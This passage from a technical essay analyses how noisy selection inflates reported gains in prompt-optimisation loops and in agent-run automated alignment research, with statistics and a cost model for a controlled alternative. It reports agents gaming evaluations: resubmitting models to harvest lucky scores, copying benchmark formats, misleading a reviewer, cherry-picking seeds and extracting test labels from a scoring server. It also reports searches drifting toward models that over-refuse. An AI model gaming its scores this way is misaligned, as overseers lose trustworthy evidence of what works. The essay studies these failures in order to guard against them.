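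Would a stricter rule do better? For a single decision with independent noise, the best threshold on the measured gain is

$$\tau^* = -\frac{\mu e^2}{s^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a proposal, $s$ is the spread of true effects and $e$ is the standard error of a measured gain. In the pilot for the 1.5B model on TREC, later rewrites had an average effect of −9.4 points and a spread of 7.1. If a rewrite changes the result on a tenth of items, $e$ is 7.9 points with 16 items, and the threshold is 11.7 points. A rewrite would have to get two more items right than the incumbent, instead of one.

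Hu and Tang compared the greedy rule with three stricter ones. McNemar's test requires significance at the 5% level on the items where the two instructions get different results. Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half the items and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half. The Bayes gate uses the pilot's $\mu$ and $s$ to estimate each rewrite's true effect, and adopts the best one if its estimated and measured gains are both positive. The table gives the real gains, in points, with 16 selection items.

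| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar's test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Bayes gate | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |

None of the stricter rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. Across all four settings, the Bayes gate scored 2.1 points lower and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test rarely adopted anything, which avoided harm on Banking77 but missed most of the available gain on TREC.

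The Bayes gate had looked better in single decisions on fresh items, where the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points and the gate raised it by 0.28, mainly because the gate adopted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. Hu and Tang also tried PACE, the earlier paired betting test, with a fixed bet of 0.5. It gained only 0.02 points per decision with 16 items, because it needs at least eight more wins than losses. With so few items, an error guarantee for each adoption therefore did little to improve accuracy. The guarantee also wouldn't have held in these loops, because they tested the best of four candidates on reused items.

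### Checking a loop's progress with an audit set

Gains were also overstated when Hu and Tang moved from small models with crude starting instructions to the newer Qwen3.5-4B with a competent one. With 16 items, reported gains across its loops averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2. GEPA, a widely used program that evolves prompts, also overstated gains with 16 validation items. Its validation scores rose by 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2.

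With 256 validation items, GEPA's reported and real gains differed by at most three points, but its real gains were no larger than with a smaller set. The larger set left less of the budget for search. After 2,250 evaluations, GEPA's pool held nine programs when it used 256 items and 91 when it used 16. So a small selection set can be adequate for search if the developer measures progress another way.

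Hu and Tang tested two such measures on 151 loops with 16 selection items. Relying on the loop's own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5. Shrinking each recorded gain cut the average bias to 0.7 points but left a typical error of 10.7, because shrinkage can't remove an error that all the candidates share. Scoring only the starting and current instructions on 64 items never used for selection removed the bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used to choose candidates. The remaining error is still about as large as the loops' average real gain of 6.2 points, so a developer who needs to confirm an improvement of a few points should set aside several hundred items.

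## How automated alignment research selects methods, and what controlled selection would cost

An agent can test a rewritten instruction as soon as a model has written it, but to test a new training method, it first has to train a model with that method. Each candidate method in automated alignment research therefore needs a training run as well as an evaluation, and adaptive sampling can shorten only the evaluation.

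### From 150 attempts to one finalist

For each of their ten searches, Chen and colleagues picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that still had plenty of room to improve on the target failure. The five agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it for up to 48 hours.

In each iteration, an agent read a shared literature survey and the results so far, then wrote a short paper describing its next method. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a larger model's behaviour. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator.

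The evaluator ran three to five safety benchmarks, which averaged about 200 items each. For each benchmark it computed the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A method that raises a pass rate from 65% to 80% closes 15/35, or 43%, of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, and it was zero if any benchmark was at or below its baseline. Methods that failed the capability gate were excluded regardless of score. The rest appeared with their code on a leaderboard that all five agents could read, so the agents could build on each other's best results.

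The researchers chose a finalist from the top three methods on the leaderboard by picking the one that scored highest on a held-out benchmark, which the agents had never seen. They then tested it with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke the failure and another rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. They also applied the method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues describe the held-out benchmark as a validation set and Petri as the test, because they didn't use Petri scores to select anything.

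### How much of the gain was luck?

The leaderboard score is the highest of roughly 150, so it overstates how well the winning method performs, but the geometric mean limits how far luck alone can raise it. A useless method has about an even chance of appearing to beat the baseline on each benchmark, and it must do so on all four to score above zero, which happens about once in 16 tries.

Suppose all 150 methods were useless and the untreated model passed 65% of the items on each of four 200-item benchmarks. The average over all 800 items would have a standard error of 1.7 points. The best of the 150 averages would be about 4.5 points too high, which is 13% of the 35-point gap to a perfect score. The leaderboard uses a geometric mean, which can't exceed the ordinary average of the same numbers, so its top score would be at most 13% on average.

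Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Luck alone is a poor explanation for most of that range. Luck is harder to rule out when the untreated model already does well. With a baseline of 90%, the same calculation gives a limit of 28%. Agents could also exceed these limits by building on lucky methods, because a new method may benefit from the same luck on the same items.

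The held-out results are stronger evidence. For each of the ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untreated model on a held-out benchmark that the researchers had not used for ranking. If these methods had no effect, all ten would win by chance about once in 1,024 times. The finalists also scored better than the untreated models on almost every Petri audit. The selection process evidently found methods with large gains even though it had no error control.

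On deception, the main run closed 82% of the gap, and Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs. The repeats show that the first result wasn't a fluke, but they don't remove the upward bias, because each run's figure is the highest score found in that run. The comparison with human researchers has a similar problem. The researchers trained each human idea with three random seeds, while each agent method was scored on the leaderboard using a single trained model, and the top method was selected from about 150.

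### Does it matter which method wins?

For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard, using 100 Petri conversations per method. They ranked only methods that had passed the capability gate with a score above zero. Lower ratings are safer.

| Failure | Untreated model | 1st percentile | 10th percentile | Near the median | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
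| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner. On deception, the two differ by 0.23 points before rounding, and each has a margin of error of more than 0.6. A 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.23 points would require about 4,000 conversations per method. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the returns really flatten, because four methods on each of two failures are too few to tell.

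If they do, a selection error among the better methods does little harm, and an evaluator should accept a near-tie instead of using more samples to resolve it. False adoptions are more worrying. The weakest deception method had a positive leaderboard score, but its audit rating was significantly worse than the untreated model's.

The choice of benchmarks mattered much more than the choice among good methods. When one team of agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. The researchers repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimizing a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, but the three winners changed the average score by less than 0.03 on benchmarks they had not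 been optimized for. A sequential test on fresh items from the original benchmark would probably have approved these winners, and been right about that benchmark, even though the methods were of little use beyond it.

A search can also exploit the uncertainty in a pass/fail check. In two week-long searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, twelve agents tried to improve ten safety dimensions at once, as scored by Petri. A model can look safer on all ten by refusing more requests, so the researchers also measured over-refusal. They rejected a model if the 95% interval for its over-refusal score lay entirely above a limit set from the untreated model.

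Both winners barely passed. The lower end of the smaller model's interval matched the limit to three decimal places, and the larger model's was 0.001 below it. Their average ratings were above the limit, so both winners probably refuse slightly more than the models they started from. When refusing more raises the score, a search over hundreds of submissions tends to end with a model that only just passes.

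### Submitting the same model again

When a leaderboard ranks every submission by its score, agents have a reason to submit the same model twice, because scores vary between runs even on the same items. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 39 methods for cheating, and 26 of them were re-runs. Ten imitated a benchmark's format in their training data, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some methods fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a finalist.

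An agent can inflate a method's score by re-running a benchmark and keeping the best result. Suppose the benchmark has 800 items, and the model's chances of passing them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score then has a standard error of 1.4 points across re-runs, and the best of ten runs is on average 2.2 points too high. That can easily change the order of methods with similar scores, but it won't make a useless method look excellent.

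One of the agents argued that a noisy score "makes replication the rational move", and under those rules it was right. An evaluator can change the incentive by averaging all the scores for the same model instead of keeping the highest. Re-running a model would then make its score more accurate without raising it on average. Checking for identical weights isn't enough to enforce this, because an agent can change the weights trivially or retrain with another seed. A final test on fresh items protects against both, as long as the agent can't repeat that test until it passes.

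### Selection rules in other pipelines

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They had far more opportunity to exploit the score, because they could send predictions for the test data to a remote server and get a score back as often as they liked. The score was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR), which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it matches a model trained on correct labels. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. Two researchers had spent a week tuning four existing methods, the best of which had a PGR of 0.23.

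The agents in that study cherry-picked random seeds, and Anthropic later reported that Claude can extract test labels from such a server. An exact score makes this simple in principle, because an agent can change one prediction and see whether the score goes up.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. A limit also does little to stop the top score from being overstated. The best of ten equally good candidates still scores 1.54 standard errors too high on average, compared with 2.65 for the best of 150.

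Results on other tasks were mixed, and all fell below the PGR of 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training, the gain was 0.5 points, which they describe as "within the noise floor". They suspect their implementation was partly to blame.

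*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) separated search from testing more carefully. Its system writes groups of test queries, each based on a different hypothesis about what triggers a failure. It uses 70% of the data for training and 20% for validation, and holds out the remaining 10%, which consists of groups that differ markedly from the rest. An agent then tries 30 combinations of training settings and data, using earlier results to choose each one. The aim is a failure rate below 5% and a capability loss of at most 1%, with as few refusals of harmless queries as possible.

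Zhang and colleagues report the settings that are Pareto-optimal on the validation data, rather than a single winner. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other setting does better on one measure without doing worse on another. They then show how these settings perform on the reserved groups. The weakness is the small sample, since their averages imply only about 110 reserved harmful queries for each type of failure. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%, a model could fail on at most one of these queries, and a model with a true failure rate of 2% would manage that only 35% of the time. On sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), one of their models failed on 5.3% of the reserved queries, which is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

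Many general research agents use a simpler greedy rule. Autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy, keeps a change to the code only if it improves the validation score. Suppose it tries 100 changes that do nothing, and each gets a score with fresh, independent noise. The $k$-th change beats the baseline and all its predecessors with probability $1/(k+1)$, so the expected number of useless changes it keeps is

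$$\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{101} \approx 4.2$$

By the end, the program has recorded a gain of about 2.5 standard errors. It keeps few candidates only because of lock-in, and would keep about 50 if it re-scored the incumbent every time.

Greedy selection can still find good solutions. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, with 100 steps per run. Autoresearch, which selects greedily, improved the test metric by 0.192 on average, where 1 is the metric's full range, and the most elaborate method, a four-stage tree search, improved it by 0.193. The agents saw only validation scores, and the benchmark tested the code with the best validation score from each run once on held-out data. For Autoresearch, validation and test gains differed by 0.033 on average. That figure ignores the direction of the difference, so it doesn't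 measure bias, but it is small compared with the gains.

Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026), in *RoboPhD*, accept noisy selection to leave more of the budget for new candidates. In each round, three programs attempt the same 20 randomly chosen problems, and the results update their ratings under Elo, a scoring system from chess. If the best program is one percentage point more accurate than the others, it wins only about 45% of rounds, compared with 33% by chance. But 1,500 evaluations allow about 21 rounds, while the prompt optimizer GEPA can validate only 7 to 13 candidates with the same budget.

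RoboPhD beat GEPA and an adapted Autoresearch on three of four benchmarks. A greedy version of RoboPhD with two programs per round performed nearly as well as the full version, so much of RoboPhD's advantage probably comes from features both versions share, such as letting the AI revise each new program after a trial run.

| Pipeline | Search effort | Score that guides the search | Final choice | Data kept out of the choice |
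|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | About 150 methods per failure | Three to five benchmarks | Best held-out score among the top three | Petri and larger models |
| Wen and colleagues | Unlimited submissions | PGR on the test data | Highest PGR | Mathematics, coding, one production trial |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 settings | Validation queries | Pareto-optimal settings | Reserved query groups and outside benchmarks |
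| Autoresearch, as tested by Zou and colleagues | 100 steps | Validation metric | Best validation score | One test run |
| Borthwick and colleagues | About 21 rounds | 20 random problems per round | Highest Elo rating | Test set |

None of these selection rules has a stated probability of error, so a developer can't tell from the rule how often it would adopt a useless method. All five pipelines do check the result on other data, which matters more than stating an error probability.

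### A controlled version for 150 candidates

The design below is a worked example that has not been published or tested. The 150 candidates, 30 minutes of training, 200-item benchmarks and 700-item capability gate follow Chen and colleagues. The size of each round, the number of new seeds and the error level are judgement calls, and a developer could reasonably choose differently.

Suppose 135 of the 150 methods leave the pass rate at 65%, twelve raise it to 75% and three raise it to 80%. These rates are averages over training runs, and the true rates of individual trained models vary around them with a standard deviation of 3 points, depending on the random seed.

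| Stage | Models | New responses per model | Total responses | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train and screen every method | 150 | 80 | 12,000 | 75 GPU-hours |
| Second round | 50 | 160 | 8,000 | – |
| Third round | 16 | 160 | 2,560 | – |
| Capability gate | 17 | 700 | 11,900 | – |
| Retrain eight methods, three new seeds each | 24 | 200 | 4,800 | 12 GPU-hours |
| Final test against the untreated model | 2 | 400 | 800 | – |
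| **Total** | | | **40,060** | **87 GPU-hours** |

The first three rows are a faster version of sequential halving that keeps all earlier samples and cuts the field to 50, 16 and then 8. Screening should use the plain average score because the geometric mean is zero if a method fails to beat the baseline on any benchmark. With ten items from each of four benchmarks, this would happen 64% of the time to a method whose true gain is ten points on every benchmark. The problem would still be serious with 80 items.

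The gate applies to the 16 methods in the third round and to the final model. Waiting until the third round avoids running 700 capability items on every method. It also wastes few places on methods that fail, since 405 of 453 methods passed the capability and over-refusal gates in the jailbreak experiment with three teams.

Retraining with new seeds removes any advantage a method gained from a lucky first seed. The developer compares the eight methods using only their new models, because it already used the original scores to select those methods. The developer will deploy only one model, so the finalist is the winning method's best-scoring new model.

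The developer then freezes the finalist and runs the paired betting test on up to 400 fresh prompts. These should come from a benchmark that neither the agents nor the earlier stages have used, so a method that works on only one benchmark is unlikely to pass. The test needs no further correction for the pool of 150, because the choice of finalist didn't depend on the new prompts and only one finalist is tested. If the developer runs ten searches, as Chen and colleagues did, and so ten tests, raising the threshold from 20 to 200 keeps the chance of any false adoption at 5%.

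At that threshold, a model that wins on 15% of prompts and loses on 5% needs about 203 prompts on average and has a better than 90% chance of passing within 400. A smaller gain on the new benchmark would take more prompts. If the prompts run out while the evidence is promising, the developer can write more and continue. Testing the runner-up after a failure would be another test, so the developer has to account for it when setting the threshold.

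To report the winner's score, the developer should run the finalist on all 400 prompts, even if the test succeeds earlier. This gives an estimate that isn't inflated by selection and has a margin of error of about four points. Stopping early would save at most a few hundred responses, a negligible part of the total.

### Counting the cost

Under equal sampling, all 150 models answer 800 safety items and 700 capability items, which makes 225,000 answers in total. The table compares this with the controlled design, using a normal approximation and assuming independent prompts. The last column gives the chance of choosing a 75% method when an 80% one was available.

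| Plan | Responses | Chooses a 75% method |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling, take the top safety score | 225,000 | 23% |
| Equal sampling, then retrain the top eight | 229,800 | 6% |
| Controlled design | 40,060 | 7% |

The improvement in accuracy comes from retraining, which a developer could add to any of the pipelines above. Dropping weak candidates early cuts the number of responses by 82% and makes the choice only slightly less reliable. It reduces the number of safety responses, which often need an AI judge, from 120,000 to about 28,000.

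GPU time falls much less, because all 150 methods still need training. For simplicity, the next table assumes that every response takes the same time, although a multiple-choice answer takes far less than a long conversation.

| Time to evaluate one model fully | Equal sampling | Controlled design | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 88 GPU-hours | 89 GPU-hours | 2% more |
| 30 minutes | 150 GPU-hours | 100 GPU-hours | 33% less |
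| 2 hours | 375 GPU-hours | 140 GPU-hours | 63% less |

Chen and colleagues worked with an evaluation budget of roughly 30 minutes. At that length, evaluation takes half of the GPU time, so reducing it can save at most half of the total. When evaluation takes less than about six minutes, the controlled design uses more GPU time than equal sampling, because retraining takes longer than the skipped evaluations would have. The design may still be worth using because it improves the choice of method and limits false adoptions.

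These figures also assume that screening on fewer items produces the same 150 candidates. That may not hold in a real search, because agents decide what to try next from the scores they see, and an 80-item score has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 1.7 for 800 items. Borthwick and colleagues found that smaller validation sets worked better on tight budgets, but in their setting the saved evaluations were used to test more candidates. When each candidate needs half an hour of training, the savings allow fewer new ones. A developer could screen on 240 items instead, which would add 16,000 responses (100 models × 160 items) and reduce the standard error to about 3 points.

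The largest remaining saving would come from training fewer candidates. In the week-long search on the 72-billion-parameter model, 112 of the 227 submissions came after the eventual winner, but nobody could have known then that it would win. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which methods will work before anyone runs them. A developer could also stop unpromising training runs partway, as Hyperband does, but that would save little on methods like the best human proposal for deception. Its author expected the target model to spend most of the half-hour generating training data and only a few minutes training on it, so there would be almost nothing to score until near the end.
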